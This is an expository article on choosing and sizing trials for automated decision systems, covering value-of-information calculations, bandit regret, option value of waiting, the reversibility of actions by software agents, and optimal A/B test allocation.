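# Experiment portfolios in automated decision-making under uncertainty

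## The choice between adopting, waiting and testing

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes choices for an organisation, such as which price to show, which patient to remind or which applicant to offer a place. Often the organisation is considering several changes and nobody knows which would help. The system can adopt one on present evidence, leave things as they are, or run small trials first. An experiment portfolio is the set of trials it runs across several such changes from one shared budget. The theory of how to choose that set belongs mostly to statistics and decision theory, and its main ideas appeared between 1933 and 1961 in work on medical treatments, military equipment and business decisions.

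### One uncertain candidate

Suppose a system sends appointment reminders for a network of clinics, and its designers have written a new message schedule. The new schedule is a *candidate*, an intervention that the system could adopt but has not yet. The *baseline* is what happens if the system adopts no candidate; here, the current schedule stays in use. A *commitment* is the adoption of a candidate for the whole population or permanently. A *trial* is a limited use of a candidate, with few patients or for a short time, to gather evidence about its effect.

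Suppose the new schedule has only two possible outcomes. If it works, patients keep 10,000 more appointments over the five years for which the clinics would use it. If it backfires, because patients start to ignore the messages, they keep 8,000 fewer. In thousands of appointments, adoption is therefore worth 10 or −8 relative to the current schedule, which is worth 0. Earlier changes of the same kind suggest a probability of 0.4 that the schedule works and 0.6 that it backfires. The system starts with these probabilities, called the *prior*, before any trial. It then updates them with the trial data to get the *posterior*.

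Adopting the new schedule without more information has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so the system should keep the current one, though the margin is small.

The choices can also be compared by *regret*, the shortfall from the best available choice. Keeping the current schedule has a regret of 10 if the new one would have worked and none if it would have backfired, so the expected regret is 4. Adopting the new schedule has a regret of 8 in the bad case, or 4.8 in expectation. The difference is again 0.8. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) called regret opportunity loss and proved that the choice with the least expected loss also has the highest expected utility.

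Suppose the clinics could learn for certain whether the schedule works before deciding. They would adopt it in the 40% of cases where it works and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Without the information, their best choice was worth 0, so perfect information is worth 4. This equals the expected regret of the best uninformed choice, and no trial of this schedule, however large, can be worth more.

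A real trial makes mistakes. Let it be right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies.

| Trial result | Chance of this result | Posterior probability that the schedule works | Worth of adopting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.44 | 0.73 | 5.09 | Adopt |
| Unfavourable | 0.56 | 0.14 | −5.43 | Keep the baseline |

The system adopts only after a favourable result, so the trial is worth 0.44 × 5.09 ≈ 2.24. The full calculation is 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 = 2.24. This is less than 4 because the trial rejects a good schedule with probability 0.08, which reduces the expected value by 0.8, and approves a bad one with probability 0.12, which reduces it by a further 0.96.

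The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the evidence instead of before. For each possible result, the best choice under the posterior has some expected value. The value of information is the average of these expected values, weighted by the probability of each result, minus the expected value of the best choice under the prior.

### Results that would change nothing

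The unfavourable result in the table adds nothing to the 2.24 because it leaves the system with the current schedule, which it would have kept anyway. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of a single result as the gain from switching away from the act that looked best under the prior, so a result that doesn't lead to a switch has zero value. A trial has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision.

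Evidence can shift the probabilities and still be worthless if it doesn't change the decision. In this example, adopting the new schedule breaks even when the probability that it works is 8/18, or about 0.444. A favourable result from a trial that is right 54% of the time raises that probability only from 0.40 to 0.439. The system would therefore keep the current schedule after either result, and the clinics would have paid for data they could not use. A trial needs to be right more than about 54.5% of the time to be worth anything.

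A trial can be worthless because the system is already confident, just as it can be because the trial is weak, since in both cases no result would change the decision. If the prior probability of success were 0.1, a favourable result from the 80% trial would raise it only to 0.31, and the system would still decline. If the prior were 0.9, an unfavourable result would lower it to 0.69, and the system would still adopt. The same trial is worth 2.24 at a prior of 0.4, but it has value only for priors between about 0.17 and 0.76.

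This analysis depends on the prior of 0.4, and a sceptic may ask where that number comes from. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that anyone who picks a decision rule already weighs the states of the world in which it does well against those in which it does badly, and that stating the weights only makes them explicit. They thought the usual alternative was worse, and complained that statisticians treated .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. Their argument is a good reason to state a prior, but it does not make a poor prior accurate. Because the break-even point here is close to the prior, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with other priors before paying for the trial.

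### The price of a trial

The net gain of a trial is the value of its information minus the losses from running it, so both must be measured in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who must decide whether a new drug should replace an old one. He can measure the outcome of that decision in patients cured, and the main loss from further testing can also be counted in patients, according to how many the test itself cures or fails to cure. He can include side effects by asking how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be for him to accept them.

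Testing the reminder schedule reduces the expected gain in at least three ways. Staff must set up and analyse the trial, an expense we assume the clinics regard as equal to 300 kept appointments, or 0.3. The trial also takes time. If it lasts one of the five years, and the gains would have come in evenly, a good schedule adopted afterwards has only four years left to run, so the 2.24 shrinks to 1.79. Finally, some patients receive the new schedule during the trial. With 5% of patients exposed for one year, the trial covers 1% of the use that full adoption would involve, so its expected effect on them is 1% of −0.8, which is negligible, although they would lose 80 appointments between them if the schedule backfired. The net gain is about 1.48, and delay accounts for most of the reduction.

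Waiting without a trial is worth 0 if nobody learns anything in the meantime. But if another network is already testing the same schedule and will publish an equally reliable result in a year, waiting is worth 1.79, more than a trial of one's own. The case for testing therefore depends partly on what others will find out anyway.

This calculation assumes that adoption is final. If the clinics could switch back with little loss, adopting at once would be worth more than −0.8. The calculation also assumes that losses add up in proportion, so that eighty missed appointments are exactly eighty times as bad as one. Raiffa and Schlaifer require this to hold over the whole range of consequences in the problem. It is plausible for missed appointments but much less so for a loss that cannot be made up later.

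### Several candidates and one budget

Most systems have more than one candidate. The clinics might also consider text messages in other languages, phone calls to patients who have missed a visit, or earlier booking. No formula produces this list. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that decision-makers use intuition to choose which options are worth analyzing, before any calculation begins.

The system usually has to choose the sizes of all the trials on the list together, because they draw on the same staff, money and patients, and a patient in one trial may be unavailable for the next. If the trials were independent of each other, the system could value each one separately, as above, and run every one that shows a net gain.

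The results may also be correlated. Suppose the system has two candidates with the odds and payoffs of the example and can adopt both. If their effects are independent, a trial of each is worth 2.24, for a total of 4.48. If both depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether patients read text messages at all, they work or fail together, and one trial informs both decisions and is worth 4.48 alone. A second trial of the same accuracy then adds only 0.26, for a total of 4.74, and the clinics would probably do better to spend the money on a different kind of candidate.

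The combined value of information about the two candidates also changes if the system can adopt only one of them. If the candidates are independent, perfect information about both is then worth 6.4, because there is a 64% chance that at least one works. Adding their separate values would give 8.

Harms also accumulate across trials, and correlation raises the chance that every trial is harmful. If five candidates each have a 0.6 chance of backfiring, independent trials will almost certainly include a harmful one, but all five will be harmful only about 8% of the time. If a single shared cause determines whether they all backfire, that figure rises to 60%. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so a system that approves each trial on its own merits cannot detect the higher chance of the worst outcome.

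### Earning during the trials or choosing well after them

A portfolio can be designed to give the people in the trials the best possible outcomes or to identify the right candidate at the end, and the best plan for one aim is a poor plan for the other.

The first aim leads to the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each round, the system picks one option, or "arm", and receives a payoff. Its *cumulative regret* is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm it picked, summed over all rounds. *Simple regret*, which applies to the second aim, is the same gap for the single arm the system recommends after the trials.

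*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives two contrasting examples from medicine. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients who need the cure, so every wrong assignment matters. A firm testing several formulas for a skin cream cares about the one it will sell, and how well the others moisturised the volunteers' skin doesn't matter.

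Which aim matters more often depends on how many people the decision will later affect. Suppose three reminder schedules lead patients to keep 80%, 75% and 70% of their appointments, and the system tries each on 100 patients with one appointment apiece. The trial's expected cumulative regret is 5 + 10 = 15 appointments. If the system then mistakenly uses the second-best schedule for 100,000 further appointments, it loses another 5,000 on average. With only 100 further appointments, the same mistake would lose 5, fewer than the 15 lost during the trial.

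The two aims conflict mathematically as well as in practice. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the upper bound on a strategy's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. Their theorem covers three or more arms with yes-or-no outcomes and distinct success rates. Let n be the number of rounds and Δ the gap between the best arm and the next best. If a strategy's expected cumulative regret stays within a constant multiple of some function ε(n), whatever the arms' payoffs, then its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)) for at least one ordering of the arms, where D is a constant that depends on the arms.

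The best arm sometimes produces only failures for a while, by chance, and looks no better than the worst. Only further trials of both arms can correct the error, but a strategy designed to protect participants gives few trials to any arm that looks poor. Under the best bandit strategies, the number of trials of inferior arms grows only with the logarithm of n, the total number of trials, and simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of n. Simple regret shrinks exponentially when every arm gets the same number of trials. Protecting participants and identifying the best arm therefore call for different algorithms, as the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also concludes.

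These results concern long series of trials. For small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found, both in theory and in simulations, that strategies designed to earn high rewards during the trials can also choose a better final arm than dividing the trials equally among the arms. When trials are few, an equal split uses many of them on plainly bad arms. A system with few trials may therefore face less conflict between earning rewards and choosing well than the theorem suggests.

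### Origins

Concern for the people inside the trial came first. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that could not wait for more. He proposed that the share of patients who receive a treatment should equal the current probability that it is the better one. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that his motive was explicitly ethical, as he hoped to spare "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry observes that Thompson wrote about fixing a fraction of patients and did not quite describe assigning them at random.

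Two years later, the method certainly involved chance. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, described a machine he had made from a cardboard box lid and ball bearings, some dulled in copper sulphate. He shook the box, let the balls line up, and read the next treatment from the order of dull and bright ones, which gave the right probability without calculation. In four runs of 40 simulated patients each, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, the useless treatment went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, compared with 20 under an equal split. The only earlier paper on the subject that Thompson knew of was his own. Robbins, Bellman, and Gittins and Jones later developed the idea, according to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), which also describes medical researchers' reluctance to use it.

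Abraham Wald developed his theory of when to stop testing during the Second World War, for tests of military equipment, and summarised it in his 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*. His test compares the evidence for two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) assigned costs to wrong actions and to sampling, and analysed when a decision-maker should act instead of continuing to sample.

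Raiffa and Schlaifer, at the Harvard Business School, turned these ideas into a method for valuing an experiment before anyone runs it, which they called preposterior analysis. They also stated an early form of the portfolio problem, in which a decision-maker can sample any of several processes and must choose how many observations to take from each before the final choice. They treated in detail only the case of normally distributed observations whose variances are known up to a common factor. They solved this case completely for two processes, but had no complete solution for more than two and suggested a numerical search over the possible allocations.

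## What makes a trial reversible and what reversibility is worth

The calculation for the reminder schedule assumed that adoption was final, but the clinics could probably return to the old schedule after a few bad months. There is less reason to test a change first if it can be undone. An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state using a known, limited amount of resources. The difficulty is deciding what the "earlier state" includes.

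### What a rollback restores

Suppose the system moves every patient to the new schedule, attendance falls, and after two months the engineers restore the old settings from a saved copy, which software engineers call a rollback. The rollback fully restores the system's own state, so the program sends exactly the messages it would have sent before the change. It does not change patients' outcomes, since someone who missed a scan in the first month still went without it. It also does not undo what people have learned or done in response. For example, some patients have blocked the clinics' number and will not see the old messages either.

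*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict standard for exact restoration by software agents, programs in which a language model operates other software. The agent must have a full record of the prior state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper therefore separates "restorable" actions from "compensable" ones, where a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost, and from actions that are hard to recover from or irreversible. Almost no trial on people can meet the condition about outsiders, because a patient has to receive the message before the clinics can learn anything from it, so most trials that people call reversible are compensable at best.

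A rollback should restore the world but keep what the system learned from the trial. The reverse is easier because, as *Revisable by Design (2026)* points out, an agent can always cut back its own working context but can only partly reverse its changes to the outside world, and it cannot recover the time it has spent. The tool described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection (2026)* preserves the lesson by returning an agent to an earlier state with a note of what went wrong.

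### The charge for closing off learning

A final choice stops the decision-maker from using anything learned later, and expected payoffs alone leave out this loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed it for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the lost value *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it arises when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

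Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version. A planner can develop the land now, permanently, or leave it and decide again next period, when she will know what it is worth. Let B(1) be the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0) that of undeveloped land, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the average over the possibilities. The quasi-option value is the value of the information she gains by waiting:

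E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The value of information is never negative, since a planner who has the information can always make the choice she would have made without it. This holds whether or not she dislikes risk.

The reminder schedule shows how counting quasi-option value can reverse a decision. If the prior probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5, adoption is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and looks attractive. We assume that adoption is final and that another network will publish a conclusive test in six months, a tenth of the five-year horizon. A system that ignores the publication values adopting now at 1 and adopting in six months at 0.9, so it adopts now. But if it waits and adopts only on good news, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. The quasi-option value is 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. Subtracting this from the value of adopting now turns the 0.1 advantage over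 adopting in six months into a deficit of 3.5.

The same reasoning is known in finance and investment as *real options*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book on investment, treat the opportunity to build a factory like a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy at a set price. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 100 today, next year the price will settle at 150 or 50 with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected net value of 100 + 100/0.1 − 1,000 = 100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives a 50% chance of 150 + 150/0.1 − 1,000 = 650, which is worth about 295 today after discounting. The option to postpone therefore adds about 195.

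Fisher argues that the two kinds of option value are formally equivalent, but his subtraction works only if waiting is the better choice both with and without the information. The reminder example doesn't meet this condition, because a system that ignored the publication would adopt the schedule at once. The option to postpone is then worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, while the quasi-option value is 3.6. The difference of 0.1 is what the schedule would have earned on average during the six months of waiting. Waiting is still the better choice under both calculations.

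### When expected learning does not favour caution

These examples assume that information arrives by itself, which is often untrue for an automated system. If nobody else is testing the schedule, the clinics can learn about it only by using it. The quasi-option value of waiting is then zero, and the prospect of learning is a reason to act.

Even when information arrives by itself, expecting it doesn't always justify caution. The argument above concerned a yes-or-no choice, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions change when the planner can choose any level of development. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general test. Let x be the size of the commitment today, π the probabilities given to the possible states of the world, and J(x, π) the best expected payoff that later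 choices can achieve. Better information spreads out the beliefs the decision-maker may hold later, without changing their average. If the marginal value of commitment, ∂J/∂x, is concave in π, this spreading lowers its average, and the best commitment today is smaller or unchanged. If it is convex, the best commitment is larger or unchanged, and if it is neither, the test is inconclusive.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. They found that expecting to learn this leads to earlier prevention only if prudence, defined as −u‴/u″ for a utility function u, is more than twice the absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′. For the common utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption, the condition becomes (γ + 1)/c > 2γ/c, or γ < 1. Many economists assume γ is above 1, in which case the condition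 fails. Someone who expects to know the danger soon can adjust later, and so has less reason to limit consumption now.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution and concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, but it holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility. The clinics' adoption is all-or-nothing and their losses simply add up, so expecting outside information is never a reason not to wait for it. If they could adopt partially and their losses grew disproportionately, they would have to check whether this was still true.

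### Small trials and reversible adoption

Return to the original prior of 0.4 and suppose that no one else is testing. The clinics can adopt the new schedule everywhere for six months, which we assume reveals the truth, and then keep it or go back. If reversal is free, this is worth

0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.52.

The first term is the expected loss during the six months, and the second is the value of choosing with perfect information for the remaining nine tenths of the horizon. They could instead try the schedule on 2% of patients for six months, with a result that is right 80% of the time. Such a trial was worth 2.24 over the full horizon, so it is worth 0.9 × 2.24 ≈ 2.02 here. Subtracting the tiny expected harm to the patients in the trial leaves about 2.01. Full adoption is worth much more, although it exposes fifty times as many people.

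Reversal usually causes some loss, however. The clinics would need to reverse in the 60% of cases where the schedule backfires, so if a reversal loses c thousand kept appointments, the value of full adoption drops to 3.52 − 0.6c. This is below 2.01 when c exceeds about 2.5. The last column of the table below shows another plan, in which the clinics start with the small trial and can still reverse adoption six months after it begins.

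| Cost of reversing full adoption | Adopt everywhere for six months | Try on 2%, then decide for good | Try on 2%, then adopt reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.52 | 2.01 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.01 | 2.66 |
| 2.5 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.01 | 2.18 |
| 7.2 or more | −0.80 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

Starting small and keeping the option to reverse is better than full adoption once reversal costs more than about 1.5. If reversal is free, adopting for six months is worthwhile even after an unfavourable trial, and the figure of 3.12 includes this. At the bottom of the table, reversing would cost at least as much as keeping the bad schedule, so the clinics would never do it.

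The deciding cost of reversal comes mostly from patients' habits. Restoring the settings takes minutes, but patients who have learned to ignore the messages may keep ignoring them. A backfiring schedule loses 1,600 appointments a year, so if the habit persists at full strength for about nineteen months after the rollback, the reversal cost reaches 2.5.

A trial's small size limits how many people it can harm while the system is still learning, and its reversibility limits how long the harm lasts after it is discovered. If the schedule backfires, six months of full adoption loses 800 appointments, while the 2% trial loses 16. An action can be small without being reversible, or reversible without being small. Sending one patient's records to the wrong person is small and irreversible, while changing the order of items on a booking page may affect everyone and leave no trace after a rollback.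 When no later action could make up for the loss, c has no finite value to put in the table.

Full adoption's lead also depends on the assumption that it reveals whether the new schedule works. With every patient on the new schedule, the clinics have no comparison group, so a drop in attendance might be due to a flu season rather than the schedule. If six months of full adoption gave the right answer only 80% of the time, it would be worth 0.9 × 2.24 − 0.08 ≈ 1.94 with free reversal, slightly less than the small trial.

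The benefit of a small trial depends on the trial staying small. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that tests they had believed were contained had affected outside organisations. A trial's size is therefore also an estimate, and its expected loss should include the chance that it affects people outside the trial.

### Estimating reversibility from experience

Engineers can specify in advance what it would take to reverse some actions. For others, a system has to estimate this from what happened after similar actions. Methods for making these estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards.

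Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability of ever returning to the state before it, across all possible ways of behaving afterwards. This is generally hard to calculate exactly, so they estimate it from the order in which states occur. For example, phone numbers often go from reachable to blocked and rarely the other way, which suggests that blocking is hard to undo. Their program takes pairs of nearby observations from recorded behaviour, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. When the network predicts the order with high confidence, the program treats the step as irreversible.

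The method scores an action a in state s by averaging, over the states that may follow, the probability that s comes later than the following state, given that both occur in the same run. Grinsztajn and colleagues give this score a partial guarantee by proving that it is at least half the true probability of returning to s under the behaviour that produced the recordings. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the program returned to s at most 10% of the time when it behaved as it did in the recordings.

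It is harder to tell whether some other behaviour could have returned. If the program takes every available action with probability at least ρ in every state, and a return within K steps is possible, the estimate must be at least ρ^K/2. This bound weakens quickly as K grows. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. With four possible moves and one move in ten chosen at random, ρ is 0.025, and the bound for K = 17 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No practical estimate could fall below that, so evidence that the method works in such cases has to come from experiments.

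Grinsztajn and colleagues tried two uses of the estimate. The first takes reward away from a program for steps that look irreversible. A program trained with no other reward learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the maximum of 200 steps. A Sokoban player with the same penalty consistently solved all of a set of 1,000 levels. The second use rejects any action that looks too irreversible and has the program pick again. They tested this on a small map where walking on the grass spoils it. The program reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly.

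The veto was learned from recordings of a program that walked at random, including on the grass, so some of the steps it blocks had to be taken first. A clinic that wanted to learn in this way which changes patients never forgive would first need records of such changes. The network can also misclassify a step as irreversible if the program always visits one state before another for no particular reason. To reduce this error, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on behaviour that keeps changing and stays partly random. An organisation that always does things in the same order would not meet that condition.

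In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) combined a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse with a way to undo bad ones. Their program records each state it leaves and checks whether it returns there within K steps. A running average of these checks estimates how reversible each action is, and the program penalizes actions with low estimates. Separately, if an action turns out much worse than expected, the simulator returns the program to the state it was in before the action. They ran each version for 100,000 episodes in two simple grid games, one with a cliff and one in which a taxi carries a passenger and can attempt illegal pick-ups and drop-offs.

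| | Ordinary learning | Penalty alone | Rollback alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff: falls per episode | 2.21 | 2.38 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Cliff: average reward | −399.8 | −427.5 | −174.9 | −179.8 |
| Taxi: illegal actions per episode | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: average reward | −1,652.9 | −1,686.1 | −551.8 | −567.1 |

The rollback accounts for the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty alone did slightly worse than using neither. The program doesn't seem to have learned to avoid the bad actions. In the taxi game, there were 111.5 rollbacks per episode with the full method, almost the same as the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning, which suggests that the program kept attempting them and the simulator kept undoing them. The rewards are also consistent with undone moves carrying no penalty. In the cliff game, 182.9 steps minus 3.4 rollbacks,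 plus a small amount for the rare remaining falls, gives the reported loss of 179.8. The experiment therefore corresponds to the top row of the clinics' table, where reversal is free.

*REVERSAL-BENCH (2026)* found that as reversibility disappeared, methods built to learn without resets and methods built for safety increasingly ended up in a trap they could not leave, while learners given a fresh start each episode remained stable. These failures did not occur in a reversible copy of the same layout, so the difficulty of the terrain was not the cause. One method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings found a path across the trap, but only after getting caught in it while exploring.

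### Undo for software agents

An agent that sends messages or edits records falls between these extremes, since it can undo only some of its actions. The survey *Always-On Agents (2026)* found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any rollback mechanism. It notes that payments, messages and records in other people's systems often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own them.

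Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than first labelled. Their experiments with real tools on made-up files and databases are more informative.

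| Action | Undo | What came back | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a file, then a colleague edits another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | The original text | The colleague's work |
| Agent saves a version in Git, a version-control program, during an unfinished merge | Git's "soft reset" | Files, staged changes and branch position | The record of the pending merge |
| Agent creates a database table, then someone adds a row | Delete the table | The original database | The new row |
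| Agent closes a browser tab with unsaved text in a rich-text editor | Reopen the tab | The page | The text |

In the file and database cases, the undo worked as designed but caused harm because it restored the earlier state too completely. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy with both later versions, then removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged. Reversing a change tends to become more disruptive during a trial, because other people build on the change the longer it stays in place. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show that undoing a change can cause harm, but not how often it does.

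When an agent can't restore an earlier state, it can sometimes compensate for the change, as a shop does with a refund. *POLAR (2026)* describes two systems that borrow this idea from database engineering. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which a dedicated undo agent reverses if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that both systems let people inspect how an action would be undone only after the agent has taken it, which is too late to help them decide whether to allow it.

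An agent may also not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks such as renewing a subscription. Each task was run once normally and once with a fault, usually a payment or other change that went through while its confirmation was lost. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs, but on the tasks they could do, they recovered from the fault 47% of the time. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21% of the time and GLM-5.2 22%.

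Changing the services made far more difference. When every service could recognise a repeated request by an identifying key and ignore it, no duplicates occurred and the two commercial models recovered in 97% of the tasks they could do, compared with 33% when only some services had this feature. Much of what makes an agent's action recoverable therefore depends on outside systems, which the organisation running a trial may not control.

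In four tasks where a fault struck halfway through a change, neither retries nor the keys that some services already accepted led to any recoveries. Checking the state of the service before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but every success came from one cloud-deployment task where the agent could see what had already happened. It failed in the other three, which involved an abandoned lock file, a partial upload it could not see and a half-built database table. Sah and colleagues used only mock services, so their figures leave out the work of getting a duplicate payment back from its recipient.

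## Dividing a fixed testing budget among candidates

An organisation with fifty candidates must decide how many patients, shops or website visitors to put into each trial, and which candidates to leave untested. Raiffa and Schlaifer had no complete solution for choosing among more than two options. The problem is easier if the organisation can adopt every candidate that looks good, because the candidates then share only the testing budget.

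### The A/B testing problem

An A/B test is a randomised trial of a change to a product, usually a website. Some users see the changed version, others see the current one, and the company compares the two groups. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) asked in *A/B Testing* how a company should divide its users among many such tests, and called this the A/B testing problem.

A firm has I candidates to test and N units, such as users, to test them on. It has a prior for each candidate's unknown effect Δᵢ relative to the baseline. If the firm tests candidate i on nᵢ units, it gets an estimate drawn from a normal distribution with mean Δᵢ and variance σ²/nᵢ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single unit's result. Each unit takes part in only one trial, so the trial sizes can add up to no more than N. After the trials, the firm can adopt any subset of the candidates, and its payoff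 is the sum of the true effects of those it adopts.

The model ignores what the units gain or lose during the trials, on the grounds that the effects of a change the firm will use for years matter far more than its effects during a week of testing. It also assumes all the trials run at once, so the firm cannot move units from a hopeless trial to a promising one.

Because the effects add up, the firm can decide on each candidate separately, and it should adopt those with a posterior mean above zero. The value of a trial with n units is then

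f(n) = E[max(posterior mean, 0)] − max(prior mean, 0).

Let f(n) be the value of the information from a trial of size n. Azevedo and colleagues call f the *production function*, by analogy with a factory that turns materials into goods. The firm must choose trial sizes that maximize f(n₁) + f(n₂) + … + f(n_I). Whether it should run a few large trials or many small ones depends on the shape of f.

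### A worked example with a normal prior

If the prior is normal, f has an exact formula, which Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derived. Let M be the prior mean, s the prior standard deviation and m = M/s. Let θ = s²/(s² + σ²/n), which is the share of the variation in trial results that comes from real differences between candidates. Then

f(n) = s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)],

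where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give the example of a firm with a single candidate and 1,000 business units, which we can think of as shops. A candidate's effect is the percentage change it causes in revenue, with M = −5, s = 5 and σ = 30. A typical candidate would therefore reduce revenue by 5%, and about one in six would raise it. The table extends the example to several candidates with the same prior and divides the shops equally among the trials.

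| Trials | Shops per trial | Value of each trial | Chance that a trial leads to adoption | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.396 | 15% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.258 | 12% | 2.58 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.169 | 9% | 3.39 |
| 27 | 37 | 0.129 | 8% | 3.49 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.058 | 5% | 2.92 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.013 | 2% | 1.33 |

The best plan is to run 27 trials, which is worth nearly nine times as much as running a single trial that includes every shop. Running 100 trials is worth less than half as much as running 27.

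The large trial does poorly because its last shops add almost nothing. Perfect information about one candidate is worth only 0.417, and the first hundred shops provide 62% of that. The thousandth shop adds 0.00002. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues showed that the value of another unit eventually falls in proportion to 1/n² for any smooth prior that gives some weight to effects near zero. At that point, more data helps only with candidates whose effects are close to zero, and mistakes about those candidates do little harm.

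Very small trials are worthless for a different reason, which is that they practically never change the firm's decision. With this prior, the firm adopts a candidate only if its measured effect is above 180/n percent. For a trial with one shop, that threshold is 180%, about six standard deviations above what the firm expects to see. With ten shops the threshold is 18%, and about one trial in sixty exceeds it. The production function therefore starts out flat and curves upwards, or is *convex*, up to n = 18. Beyond that point it is *concave*, meaning that each additional shop adds less than the one before. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz made a general version of this argument in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

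### The best size for a trial

The best number of trials is the budget divided by the trial size that maximizes the value per unit, f(n)/n. In the example, value per shop peaks at 0.0035, when each trial has about 37.5 shops. No division of 1,000 shops can therefore be worth more than 1,000 × 0.0035 = 3.5. The firm can reach this limit by running about 27 trials of the best size (1,000/37.5).

In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general rule for normal priors with a mean of zero or below. Let x* be the trial size that maximizes f(n)/n.

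- If N is smaller than x*, the firm should put all its units into one trial.
- If N is at least x* and there are enough candidates, it should run about N/x* trials of size x* and leave the other candidates untested.
- If there are fewer than N/x* candidates, it should test them all equally. Each trial is then larger than x*, where f is concave, so moving units from one trial to another would lose more than it gained.

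With only ten candidates, for instance, the firm should give each of them 100 shops.

Firms usually choose trial sizes by a *power calculation*, which finds how many units a trial needs to detect a given effect with a given probability, often 80%. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues calculated that the firm would need about 890 shops for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% gain at the customary 5% significance level. It could then test only one candidate at that size, for a value of 0.39. The power calculation doesn't include the prior or what the firm could learn by using the same shops to test other candidates.

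The best trial size, x*, depends heavily on the prior mean, M. If M were −2.5 instead of −5, x* would fall to about 14 shops and the firm should run about 70 trials. If M were −10, x* would be just over 100 shops and the firm should run about ten trials. If M were zero, the convex part of the curve would disappear, because even weak evidence could change the decision, and the firm should test every candidate.

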